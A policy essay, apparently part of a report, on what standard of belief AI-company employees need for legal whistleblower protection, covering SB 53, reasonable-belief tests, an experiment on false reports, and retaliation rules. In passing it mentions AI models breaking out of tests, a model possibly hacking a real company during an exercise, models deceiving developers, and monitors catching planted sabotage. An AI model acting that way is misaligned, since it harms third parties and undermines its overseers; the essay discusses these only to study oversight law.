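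Ruth's worry implies a 0.8% chance of an explosion and Owen's a 1% chance, so a manager might treat them alike. But Ruth has strong grounds to believe that a danger exists, while Owen thinks it almost certainly doesn't. They also need different things from the manager. Owen needs a check, and he can find out in ten minutes whether there is a disaster or nothing by opening the update and looking for the limit. Ruth needs a repair, because even if tests made her 100% sure of the fault, the chance of an explosion would still be only 1%.

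In the decision rule, *p* is how sure the employee is that the problem exists, and *B* includes the size of the danger. Suppose that preventing an explosion that would otherwise be certain is worth 10,000. If the problem exists, Ruth's report removes a 1% chance of an explosion, so its benefit is 100. If the harm of a false alarm is 20, her threshold is 17%. She is 80% sure, so she should report. If she multiplied 80% by 1% and compared the result, 0.8%, with her threshold, she would wrongly keep quiet because she had counted the 1% twice.

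Owen's report would gain the full 10,000 if he were right, so his threshold is only about 0.2%. His 1% is above that, so under the rule he should report too, at least if he can't check the update himself. A law that protects only a reasonable belief in a danger would protect Ruth but not Owen.

### Objections to a numerical threshold

Many judges distrust percentages, and a Washington robbery case shows why an employee might be wary of writing one down. Three young men robbed a woman at night. She later picked one of them out from photographs and rated her certainty "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten. A trial court found him guilty on her evidence alone. In 2004 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed that finding, partly because an earlier survey suggested that judges wanted more than 70% or 80% certainty. A dissenting judge called the attempt to put numbers on the standard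 of proof "a search for fool's gold", as Seltzer and colleagues recount. The woman may have meant only that she was fairly sure. Similarly, if an employee writes "I'm 30% sure", the company's lawyer could ask in court how anyone can believe something they think is probably false.

The employee may also have no idea of the prior, which is the chance of a fault before any sign appears. In the example it was 2%. If only 0.2% of systems were faulty, the same sign would raise the chance to just 1.6%, too little to justify even a question to a colleague. If 10% were faulty, it would raise the chance to 47%, enough for an outside report. Nobody has a record of 1,000 comparable AI models to estimate the prior from, and companies change their methods so quickly that an old record might give the wrong figure.

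An invented prior can be worse than none. The web edition of *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (Seltzer and colleagues, 2016) describes how Richard Feynman criticised NASA after the Challenger disaster for turning engineers' subjective judgements into figures while ignoring the historical data. The resulting estimates of risk were far too low.

Real statistics may not measure the probability in question. In *Kansas v. Glover*, a deputy had stopped a vehicle because its owner's driving licence had been revoked, and the Supreme Court accepted his assumption that the owner was driving. Justice Sotomayor (2020) dissented, pointing out that neither of the studies the majority cited showed how many people with revoked licences in Kansas keep driving. One mixed revoked licences with suspended ones, and the other covered only drivers in fatal crashes. An employee who has read about every AI model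 that broke out of a test likewise can't tell how often models do so, because nobody publishes a list of the models that didn't.

Sotomayor also argued that statistics about a group can't replace suspicion of the individual. Her point matters a great deal if an employee's reason for accusing a colleague of faking a result is that other people in the industry have done so, but less if the suspicion is about a model, since a base rate for similar models is a sensible place to start.

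An employee with no prior estimate of how likely a fault is can still measure how strongly a warning sign suggests one. In the example, the sign is eight times as common in faulty systems as in sound ones, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by eight whatever the prior is. The employee could run the same test on older models that have caused no trouble. The sign deserves attention if it appears in none of them, but means little if it appears in half.

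Very large harms cause a different problem. If an employee values preventing a global catastrophe at 10 million and counts a false alarm as a loss of 20, the threshold is about 1 in 500,000. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 500,000 from one of 1 in 50 million, so employees following the rule would report almost anything they could imagine. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous but barely possible reward.

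The rule in *Terry* would avoid this problem, because it requires specific facts however high the stakes are. Owen could meet it if he had noticed that the update's release notes no longer listed the pressure limit, but someone who simply distrusts updates could not. The rule would exclude some worries that turn out to be right, but an authority cannot investigate a worry that comes with no facts to check.

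In *Reasonable Suspicion and Mere Hunches*, Lerner objects that requiring police officers to state their reasons favours those who can explain themselves well to a judge, whether or not they are good at spotting criminals. He would give more weight to how often an officer's stops succeed. Employees at AI companies would be hard to assess this way, because most will raise a serious alarm once or never. But his criticism applies to them too, since an experienced evaluator may sense that something is wrong with a transcript before they can explain why. A colleague can sometimes help find the reason, which is another argument for keeping the threshold for asking very low.

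The rule also adds up gains and losses as if one person bore them all. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of children with fractures in which hospitals were four times as likely to report Black and Latino children as white children, regardless of how likely the injury was to be abuse. A threshold of 17% might be right on average and still be unfair if most of the false alarms fall on the same families. In an AI company, they might fall on a junior contractor whose name is on the test, while the executives who set the release date are unaffected.

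The employee's own losses are the hardest to include in this calculation, because an employer can retaliate against a true report as easily as a false one. Suppose retaliation means a loss of 10 for the employee either way. Adding this loss to the harms of an outside report raises the threshold from 17% to 25%. But most of the report's benefit of 100 goes to the public. If the employee personally gains only 5 from preventing a disaster, reporting leaves the employee worse off even when the danger is certain.

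## Which standard suits evidence about AI systems?

Employees of the same AI company can have different kinds of concern. Our tester has a borderline result of three attack plans in 40 runs. Suppose three colleagues are worried too. A release coordinator has noticed that the latest model went out without the outside review that the company's safety framework requires for every new model. An analyst reading the logs of a hacking exercise has found a passage in which the model wrote that its target was a real company, but the analyst doesn't know whether the test machine could reach the internet. A researcher has seen no incident but fears that the company will lose control of its models, because they are improving faster than the methods for overseeing them.

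Lawmakers could choose a standard that protects all four of them, or one so strict that it protects only the release coordinator.

### Honest belief

The most lenient proposal is to protect anyone who honestly believes what they report. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised Daniel Kokotajlo and other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter without charge, would have preferred this standard in SB 53. Engineers must predict how a judge would rate their evidence to know whether they have "reasonable cause to believe" in a danger, and Lessig thinks this forces them to act as lawyers or risk analysts. Under an honest-belief standard, they would only need to know whether they believe what they are reporting.

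The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) makes a similar case in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, written while the bill was pending. AIWI wanted the bill to cover every report not made in bad faith, because a problem that turns out to be catastrophic may at first "look odd" to the researcher who finds it. It also thought the authorities had little reason to fear hundreds of reports about small risks, since only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people could make such reports.

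But Lessig's change would not have helped our tester under SB 53, no matter how sincere the tester was, because the danger clause would still have left out cyberattacks that a human directs.

Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, an American group that defends whistleblowers, objects to all good-faith tests. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that they were "very dangerous" because they put the whistleblower's motives on trial, so the case becomes a judgement of the person (openparliament.ca). If our tester had recently lost a promotion to the manager who approved the release, the company's lawyer could focus on that and say little about the transcripts.

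Lessig and Devine disagree less than they seem to, because "good faith" can mean either an honest belief or a pure motive. Lessig means honest belief, and a law can exclude the other meaning by stating that motives don't matter. But part of Devine's objection remains, because if the law requires only honesty, an employer who wants to dispute the employee's grounds has to attack the employee's sincerity. A law that also requires reasonable grounds lets both sides argue about the grounds instead.

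### What a peer could believe

Devine prefers a reasonable-belief test, under which the whistleblower must genuinely believe the report and peers with similar knowledge and experience "could agree with you—not that they have to". *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends a similar standard for AI companies and adds that motives should be irrelevant. Koch founded AIWI, so the organisation's advice has become stricter since it commented on the draft of SB 53. It now recommends a good-faith standard only for access to a company's internal channel.

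Ganz and Koch's guide would protect a belief if a reasonable person with similar expertise "would believe the same", whereas Devine requires only that such a person could believe it. Suppose ten evaluators read our tester's transcripts, and four of them think the plans are dangerous. Devine's version protects the tester, because a competent peer could agree. Under the guide's version, a judge might decide that the typical evaluator would not agree, and the tester would not be protected.

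The choice between "could" and "would" matters a great deal for AI, because the specialists AISI interviewed disagreed about whether honeypots produce meaningful evidence. A law that used "would" might exclude most borderline results, which are the ones an investigation could do most to clear up. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, American judges already ask what an observer "could" reasonably conclude, and a law for AI companies should use the same word.

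The peer should probably come from outside the company. Evaluators who read alarming transcripts every day could become as used to them as NASA's managers were to damaged O-rings. A judge who asked an evaluator's own team might then hear that such results were normal.

Judges can also make a reasonable-belief test much harder to meet than its wording suggests. In WNYC Studios' *WikiLeaks and Protections for Federal Whistleblowers*, Devine complained that "irrefragable" proof, the phrase from John White's case, was a far higher standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Federal Circuit took five years to confirm that whistleblowers didn't need such proof, and meanwhile employees had to decide whether to speak.

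### Evidence that would convince an outsider

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a much stricter test for engineers considering going public about a dangerous product. In the passage reproduced in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, he says they may do so if the product will cause serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board. He then adds two conditions. Engineers must have documented evidence "that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

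The two extra conditions determine when an engineer has a duty to go public. Someone who meets only the first three is still morally permitted to do so. This is easy to miss in later versions such as TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineering students that puts all five conditions in one list. De George had good reason to set a high standard, because he was asking when people must risk their careers. But a law on retaliation should also protect people who choose to speak when they have no duty to.

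If protection depended on meeting De George's evidence test, people would be unprotected when their warnings are most useful. On the night before the Challenger launch, an impartial observer might well have found Roger Boisjoly's evidence inconclusive, and it could convince everybody only after seven people had died.

TU Delft's version is a little easier to meet, because the evidence can be "accessible" and need not be in the employee's possession. This helps at an AI company, where the logs are on the employer's servers and an employee might be dismissed for copying them. Our analyst could give an investigator the date of the exercise and the run number without copying the log.

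In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis argues that De George's standard theory has "a flood of exceptions" among real cases. For example, Boisjoly's testimony to the Rogers Commission came too late to prevent the Challenger disaster. Davis would justify such disclosures on the grounds that employees should avoid complicity in their organisation's wrongdoing, whatever else speaking up achieves. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the theory and the Challenger case. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* objects that De George takes no account of the moral courage his rules demand. Legal protection reduces the courage people need, which is another reason not to reserve that protection for those with the best evidence.

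The complicity view suits our release coordinator, who knows that the company skipped a review and that their own work helped release the model. They can object to that without predicting that anyone will get hurt.

### Asking for more as the audience grows

De George also required engineers to raise concerns with their superiors and the board before going public. Some lawmakers require stronger evidence at each step of this kind of sequence. In Britain, for example, workers need stronger grounds to tell a regulator than to tell their employer. The law might require an AI company's employees to act in good faith when they report internally, to hold a belief that a peer could share when they report to an authority, and to have evidence that would convince an outsider when they go public.

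A false alarm arguably does more harm as more people hear it, so the decision rule gives a higher threshold for public disclosure. Ganz and Koch's guide partly follows this pattern, but they advise against protecting public disclosure in the United States at all because it would be "unprecedented" there. "Unprecedented" is too strong, since the Whistleblower Protection Act protected what Teresa Chambers told The Washington Post about her parkway patrols. AIWI's comments on the draft of SB 53 recommended protecting employees who go public when an authority has mishandled their report, when the danger is very urgent, or when they fear that someone will destroy the evidence.

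A rising standard has a serious weakness: an employee's evidence may not improve between one report and the next. Suppose our analyst asks a manager whether the test machine had internet access, and the manager replies that it's none of the analyst's business and blocks their access to the network settings. The analyst now needs stronger grounds to go to an authority than they needed to ask the manager, and the manager has refused to supply them. A company could keep every doubtful concern internal by declining to check it.

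Lawmakers could fix this by letting a refusal to check count as a reason to report the concern to an authority. A refusal is weak evidence that the model reached a real system, because managers refuse requests for many reasons. But it shows that the analyst can't settle the question internally, and an authority could settle it with one request for the network settings. The law would then require stronger evidence only for publication, where a mistake is hardest to undo.

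### Reporting a broken commitment instead of a danger

Lawmakers can also change what an employee must believe, rather than how strongly. Under SB 53, employees don't have to predict a catastrophe to report that a large frontier developer has departed from its safety framework, misdescribed its risks or failed to report an incident.

The release coordinator needs only the framework and the release record to identify a breach. If the framework requires an outside review and the record contains none, the coordinator has strong grounds to report a breach, even if the model is safe. LawAI worries, however, that people will be discouraged from reporting a new kind of risk if they have to estimate its harm.

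An authority can also do more with such a report. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has endangered people without breaking a law. A missing review is a breach the Attorney General can pursue. Such reports may also lead companies to keep their staff better informed, because employees who know that their company has already reported an incident to the state have no reason to report it themselves.

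Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, would take this approach further. They complain that developers must submit an assessment of catastrophic risk but don't have to describe particular risks or update the assessment when they find a new one. This leaves that burden to employees. California's Office of Emergency Services could specify what an assessment must contain. More detailed requirements would make it easier for an employee to see that the company has missed one.

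But companies write their own safety frameworks, and a vague commitment is hard to break. Our tester can't say whether the company broke its framework without knowing what "significant" help means. Reporting a broken commitment therefore often means being unsure what a rule requires instead of being unsure what will happen. Penalties for broken commitments could even make frameworks worse by giving companies a reason to commit to less.

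The duty to report incidents also has large gaps. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. LawAI concludes that when a developer fails to give a 24-hour warning of imminent death or injury, employees will probably be able to report most such failures only after some harm has occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer. Therefore, if nobody was injured and the damage was limited, our analyst's suspicion would probably not concern a missed report, even if the model had broken into a real company.

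A company can miss a danger without breaking any commitment, because nobody thought of the danger. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tried the kind of exercise in which Mythos 5 later behaved badly. A company in that position could run every test it had promised and publish accurate results, and an employee who sensed that something was missing would have no breach to report.

Some breaches endanger nobody, such as filing a report a day late. Suppose a company skips 20 required steps in a year, and one of the omissions hides a serious fault. An authority that follows up a report of each omission will confirm 20 breaches but find only one danger, so it shouldn't treat the number of breaches as the number of dangers. Following up every report may still be a good use of its time if each check takes an afternoon.

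### An experiment on lenient and strict protection

Lenient standards also protect people whose reports are false. In a survey of the economic research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) write that protecting whistleblowers reduces the harm they suffer but may encourage claims without merit. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested this with 600 people, nearly all students, at the University of Hamburg.

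The participants played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. An employer could break a rule and gain 50 points at the expense of a powerless bystander. The employee decided whether to ask a prosecutor to investigate, both if the employer had broken the rule and if they hadn't. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and had to pay to find out if it was true. If the employer had broken the rule and the prosecutor investigated, the employer paid a fine of 60 points. At the end of each round, the employer could dismiss the employee unless the employee had protection.

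Half of the employees were "weak", meaning they earned the employer less than a replacement would. They could expect to lose their jobs whether or not they reported anything, so protection was valuable to them even if they had nothing to report.

The researchers varied how an employee could get protection. An earlier version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), called protection "belief-based" if it was easy to get and "fact-based" if the rules were stricter. Where results differ for weak and strong employees, the table gives those for weak employees first.

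| Who had protection | Reported real rule-breaking | Made a false report | Reports investigated | Employers who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% | 38% / 42% |
| Anyone who reported (belief-based) | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% | 39% / 56% |
| Anyone whose report an investigation confirmed (fact-based) | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% | 20% / 46% |
| The same, but investigations missed 30% of rule-breaking | 86% / 76% | 22% / 17% | 73% | 32% / 65% |

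Belief-based protection encouraged people to report real rule-breaking, but it also led most weak employees to make false reports. Some strong employees did so too, although employers almost never dismissed them for keeping quiet. Ten of the 44 always made a false report when they had the chance. They seem to have treated a report as insurance, since they were on average more averse to risk than the 16 who never made a false report.

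Prosecutors became more sceptical. With no protection, 71% of reports were true, compared with 58% under belief-based protection, and prosecutors investigated far fewer of them. This more than cancelled out the extra reporting. The figures imply that prosecutors investigated about 71% of all rule-breaking when nobody had protection and about 61% when every reporter had it, counting the cases they looked into without a report. Employers broke the rule at least as often as before. (The rise from 42% to 56% was not statistically significant.)

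Fact-based protection prevented most of the false reports and lost few of the true ones. Mechtenberg and colleagues still don't recommend it as a policy, because real employees would have to wait for an investigation or a court to prove them right. They mention Brigitte Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who correctly reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

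### How far the experiment applies to AI

The biggest difference from an AI company is that the employees in Hamburg knew whether the employer had broken the rule, so a false report was a lie. Our tester doesn't know whether the attack plans would work, and neither does anyone else. If the tester thinks there is a 30% chance that they would, and the law protects only confirmed reports, the tester can expect a 70% chance of losing protection for an honest report. A student who saw the employer break the rule faced that risk only if an investigation could miss the violation.

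Investigations of AI systems will often miss problems, since a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a danger is absent. The last row of the table is therefore the most relevant to strict protection. When investigations missed 30% of rule-breaking, employers broke the rule significantly more often than when they were perfect. A strict standard depends on a reliable way to find out who was right, and AI evaluation doesn't yet provide one.

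The belief-based rule in the experiment was also more lenient than a real reasonable-belief test. Mechtenberg and colleagues assumed that every report would pass, so employees needed no evidence. Under a real test, a judge could reject a claim from an employee who had no transcript, log or other facts to show. The researchers anticipate this objection and argue that inside information is often too complex for judges to tell a reasonable claim from an unfounded one. That is a real concern for AI evaluations, but it supports giving judges expert help as much as it supports a stricter standard. The results are therefore better evidence against protecting every report than against protecting reports based on a belief that a peer could share.

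The prosecutors' loss of trust is more likely to carry over. AIWI points out that few people could report such risks, so an authority has less reason to fear too many reports. But an authority that gets only 40 reports a year may still stop reading them closely if most are worthless. In Hamburg, prosecutors were more suspicious than they needed to be. They investigated 79% of reports under fact-based protection, compared with 93% when nobody had protection, even though the reports under fact-based protection were at least as likely to be true.

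After the main experiment, participants decided how to split some money with a stranger. Under belief-based protection, prosecutors who split it equally were about 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept everything. An authority may respond better to doubtful reports if its staff worry about the people at risk than if they worry mainly about wasted inquiries.

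### When an inspection gives the employee away

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* mathematically models a problem that the Hamburg experiment mostly left out. An authority wants to act on reports it can't verify, but a manager can threaten to punish the employee if the authority intervenes.

Suppose the authority inspects a company whenever an employee reports something and never otherwise. The manager then knows from any inspection that somebody reported. If the manager threatens to retaliate after any inspection, the employee keeps quiet and the authority gets no reports.

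The authority can better protect employees who report by making its inspections weaker evidence that someone has reported. Suppose it inspects 60% of companies where an employee has reported something and 30% of the others, and a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee has reported. Out of 100 such companies, 10 have a report, and the authority inspects 6 of those and 27 of the other 90. Only 6 of the 33 inspections follow a report, so an inspection raises the manager's suspicion from 10% to about 18%. A manager who punished the most likely suspect after every inspection would usually punish someone who had not reported anything.

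Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that formal anonymity may protect an employee very little when only a handful of people could have known. This applies well to AI companies because so few people know about any particular result. A report with our tester's three transcripts attached could hardly have come from anyone but the tester, the colleague or the manager. A law that protects only people who supply documents therefore makes it easier to work out who reported.

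An authority would find it hard to follow the model completely. If it ignored a credible report about nerve agents to hide that someone had sent it, and an attack followed, it would struggle to justify its decision. Inspecting companies without a report is easier to defend, but the authority needs the power to make routine checks, which are much simpler when companies have specific commitments to check against.

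### The four concerns compared

The table shows how the four employees would fare under each standard. It assumes that the first four standards apply to any specific danger to the public, with no casualty threshold. The version of the rising standard used here requires good faith for a report inside the company and a belief that a peer could share for a report to an authority.

| Concern | Good faith | Belief a peer could share | Documents that would convince an outsider | Rising standard | Broken commitment |
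|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester: borderline result | Protected | Protected | Not protected yet | Company and authority | Depends on what "significant" means |
| Coordinator: skipped review | Protected if they honestly see a danger | Protected if a peer could see a danger | Proves the omission but not a danger | Company, and authority if a peer could see a danger | Protected |
| Analyst: possible break-in | Protected | Protected after easy checks | Not protected until someone confirms the connection | Company at once, authority after easy checks | Probably not protected |
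| Researcher: general fear | Sincere, but no specific danger | Peers may agree, but no specific danger | Not protected | Perhaps the company | Not protected |

The coordinator has the best evidence of the four but could still lose under a standard based on danger. A missing review doesn't show that the model is harmful, and the coordinator may have no opinion on whether it is. A standard based on commitments clearly suits this case better. But if lawmakers protected only reports about commitments, they would leave out the analyst's report, which might be about the most serious event of all. They can protect both kinds of report.

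For the tester and the analyst, the best standard seems to be a belief that a peer could share. It requires facts that someone else can examine, and it doesn't put them at a disadvantage for working in a field where experts disagree. De George's test would protect them only after an investigation was finished. A good-faith standard would protect them just as well, but it would also protect an analyst who had misread the log and ignored the network settings on the next page.

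People disagree about these standards partly because they worry about different people. Lessig worries about an engineer who says nothing because the law is too hard to understand, Devine about one who has already spoken and now faces a hostile lawyer, and Mechtenberg and colleagues about a prosecutor who can't tell which employees are lying. The rising standard addresses some of these worries because the engineer can first raise a concern inside the company without legal advice, and the authority receives reports that include some facts.

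The researcher is the hardest case. The researcher's fear may be correct, and many of the insiders Mills interviewed shared it. But agreement among colleagues isn't evidence by itself, and an authority that received the report would have nothing to look up, test or request. Even a good-faith standard wouldn't protect the researcher if the law covered only specific dangers. Removing that limit would protect opinions about the whole industry, which is closer to protecting free speech than reports. The "Right to Warn" signatories addressed such opinions separately, by asking companies to support open criticism.

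The researcher may still find something to report by asking what caused the fear. Perhaps the company's monitoring caught nine out of ten planted sabotage attempts in March but only six out of ten in October, and nobody has changed the release schedule. Another specialist could check those figures and might well find them alarming.

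## How can the law protect people whose concern turns out to be wrong?

Suppose a water engineer eventually reads our tester's three attack plans and finds that none would have worked. By then the company has released the model, nobody has attacked a water utility, and the manager who attributed the three runs to chance seems to have been right. If the tester lost their job over the report, the judge who hears the case will know all this.

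The rules on belief help protect these employees, because judges should consider only what an employee knew when making the report. The same rule applies to employees who turn out to be right. Former xAI engineer Devin Kim says he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He argues in his complaint that Grok proved him right by comparing itself to Hitler, as Сизов (2026) reports in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*. Grok did so in July 2025, about two months before Kim left. The incident could support any warning he gave afterwards, but it can't make an earlier one reasonable.

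Ganz and Koch would have the law ignore both the employee's motives and any earlier disclosure of the same information, because employers often use these arguments to defeat valid claims. Ignoring motive matters most when the employee was wrong, because it is easy to blame a mistaken report on a grudge.

### Proving why the employee lost the job

An employee with a reasonable belief must still show that the punishment was connected to the report. Suppose the tester tells California's Attorney General about the missing tests. Five weeks later, the company fires the tester for copying files to a personal laptop, which the tester had in fact done.

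SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law use two steps to decide whether a dismissal was retaliation. The employee must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main reason. According to the California law firm Shouse Law, typical evidence includes a dismissal soon after the boss learned of the report, witnesses, or emails in which the boss complained about it.

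The employer must then show that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" if the employee had never reported anything. It needs clear and convincing evidence, which the judges in McCauliff's survey put at about 75% certainty. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired the tester over the laptop anyway, the tester should win. The company could strengthen its case by showing that it had fired three other people that year for copying files.

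In 2022 the California Supreme Court confirmed that this test governs claims under the general law, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Under the older test for retaliation, the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that it is a pretext, which would be hard for a tester who really had copied the files.

Neither step depends on whether the attack plans worked, so the company can't win by proving that the model was safe. An employee who was right about a danger can still lose if the company would have fired them anyway.

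It can be hard to tell whether a reason is independent when the alleged misconduct is part of how the employee raised the concern. The dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals, which Huo reported, could raise this problem. If one of the three researchers had shared sensitive information to make a protected report, a judge would have to decide whether the company punished the researcher for the sharing or for the report. The researchers' public posts raise a more basic problem, because neither California law protects statements made to the general public.

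### The first 90 days

Since January 2024, California law has made the first step easier for employees. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected act, the law presumes that the two are connected, under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 98.6* (2024). The employee has to show only that the employer knew of the act and punished them within that time, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) explains. The employer can rebut the presumption. In the committee's example, an employer can still fire a worker who is caught stealing the day after making a complaint, because it can prove the theft.

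The bill's author argued that employees needed this help because the state was dismissing just over 90% of retaliation complaints, largely for lack of proof of the employer's motive. The figure doesn't show how many of those complaints deserved to succeed. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that judges already considered timing, and that 90 days may mean little if, for instance, the employee received a pay rise in between.

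Farella Braun + Martel's *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law* adds that once the employer gives a legitimate reason, the employee must show that the reason is a pretext. The older test works this way, but it is unclear how this step combines with the requirement of clear and convincing evidence. The new law is meant to help employees, so a judge would probably not let it make their position worse.

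The presumption applies to the general whistleblower law, so it should help our tester, who reported a breach. It may not help a colleague who reports a danger under SB 53, because it refers to Chapter 5 of one part of the Labor Code and SB 53's rules are in Chapter 5.1, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) shows. However, the presumption also refers to the exercise of "any rights afforded them", which might be broad enough to include SB 53.

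Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add the same 90-day presumption to Senator Grassley's bill. But finding out whether an AI system is dangerous can take longer than 90 days. If the company spends four months testing the attack plans and then finds that they don't work, the tester loses the presumption just before the manager has the most reason to be angry. Lawmakers could fix this by starting the 90 days when the company closes its investigation.

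### Findings that are part of the job

Testers report tentative findings as part of their job, which makes their reports duty speech. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that someone who was "merely doing their job" was not a whistleblower. California's general whistleblower law prevents this argument by protecting reports "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties".

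SB 53's danger clause does not expressly protect reports that employees make as part of their jobs. However, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so if a judge excluded those reports, the clause would protect very little. It would still be safer for lawmakers to make the protection explicit.

Employers have a fair concern about duty speech, meaning reports that employees make as part of their jobs. A tester who files a finding every week will always have filed one in the past 90 days, so any dismissal might look like retaliation. But a routine finding is a protected report only if the tester has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a breach of law or a danger of the kind the law covers, so a note that the model got two sums wrong would not count.

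### Refusing to take part

Suppose the manager asks the tester to sign a public summary saying that the model passed its cyberattack tests. The tester refuses, reasonably believing that the summary would be misleading under SB 53. A judge later decides that the summary was accurate.

The tester would be much worse off for refusing than for reporting. The general law protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, and it doesn't mention the employee's belief. Read literally, it requires the employee to be right. California added this protection in 2003 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, according to a court opinion in the SCOCAL archive.

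Grassley's bill doesn't protect employees for refusing orders. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who refuses an order they reasonably believe would require them to break a federal law or a state law on AI. A refusal can stop a project where a report would not, so an employer could reasonably ask the employee to explain the refusal. But an employee who has to choose between signing a false statement and losing their job can't wait for a judge to interpret the law.

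### Advice from a lawyer

An employee who is unsure whether a concern is worth reporting might sensibly ask a lawyer, but neither California law lists the employee's own lawyer among the people who can receive a protected report. The general law forbids retaliation against someone because the employer believes they "may disclose" information, which could help an employee whose manager finds out about the appointment. SB 53's section, which FindLaw reproduces, protects covered employees only "for disclosing" something.

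The employee may also have to show the lawyer confidential material. A trade secret is information that is valuable because a company keeps it secret, and someone who wrongly discloses one can be sued or even criminally charged. LawAI explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

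The word "suspected" suits uncertain employees because they don't have to believe there was a violation. But they must suspect a violation of the law. Our tester, who suspects a breach of the safety framework, could show a lawyer the transcripts. The colleague who tests whether the model helps with chemical weapons may know of a grave danger without suspecting a breach. SB 53 would protect that colleague from dismissal for telling the Attorney General about the danger, but the trade-secret immunity would not clearly apply, even to a conversation with a lawyer. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of suspected dangers made through the same confidential routes.

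California's general law has an exception for action that employers take against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The tester might therefore be immune from a lawsuit for disclosing a secret but still have trouble contesting a dismissal for it. SB 53's section has no such exception.

### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement can keep an employee quiet even if no judge would enforce it. When Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced their bill, the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) said AI companies' agreements discouraged disclosures to the federal government. No contract, including one that sends disputes to private arbitration, could waive an employee's rights under the bill.

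SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing any rule, regulation, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. LawAI had criticised an earlier draft for omitting contracts, which probably left individual agreements uncovered.

These provisions do less for people who are unsure. An agreement is unenforceable only against a protected report, so employees who doubt that their grounds are good enough must also doubt that they are free to speak. Gitau and colleagues would therefore make it illegal to discourage protected reports, including through an agreement that an employee "could reasonably" understand as forbidding them. They take the idea from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from impeding people who want to contact the agency. Lawyers for OpenAI employees relied on SEC rules in a 2024 complaint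 to the agency about the company's agreements.

### People who work for an outside evaluator

Grassley's bill covers independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for their work. An evaluator paid by a separate testing organisation may therefore have no claim against the AI company whose model they test. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, whether or not the company pays them.

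They point out that Congress and the courts have closed similar gaps before. The Department of Labor had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

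Evaluation organisations also need a different remedy. If an AI company responds to an organisation's mistaken warning by refusing to let it test the next model, nobody has lost a job, so there is no back pay to award. Gitau and colleagues would let organisations bring claims, and a judge could then order the company to restore their access.

### Shares, visas and early court orders

Many AI employees receive much of their pay in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with that pay, half of it in equity, is out of work for a year. A court that counts only salary would put the loss at about $279,000. Grassley's bill would double back pay, bringing the award to about $557,000, which only matches the engineer's total pay for the year. If the court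 also counted the equity, the doubled award would be about $1.1 million.

It isn't clear that courts would count equity as wages, especially if the employee did not yet own the shares outright. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent case, Shah v. Skillz, in which the court held that stock options are not wages. They want the bill to name equity.

Money is little help to an employee who has to leave the country, and many AI workers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending, if they can make a credible case that retaliation has put their immigration status at risk. Ganz and Koch's guide instead suggests temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe that "the disclosed behaviour occurred". The proposal based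 on retaliation is better because the guide's wording could exclude someone whose reasonable concern had already proved wrong.

An early court order can keep an employee in their job while the case continues. Under SB 53, a judge must issue an appropriate order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

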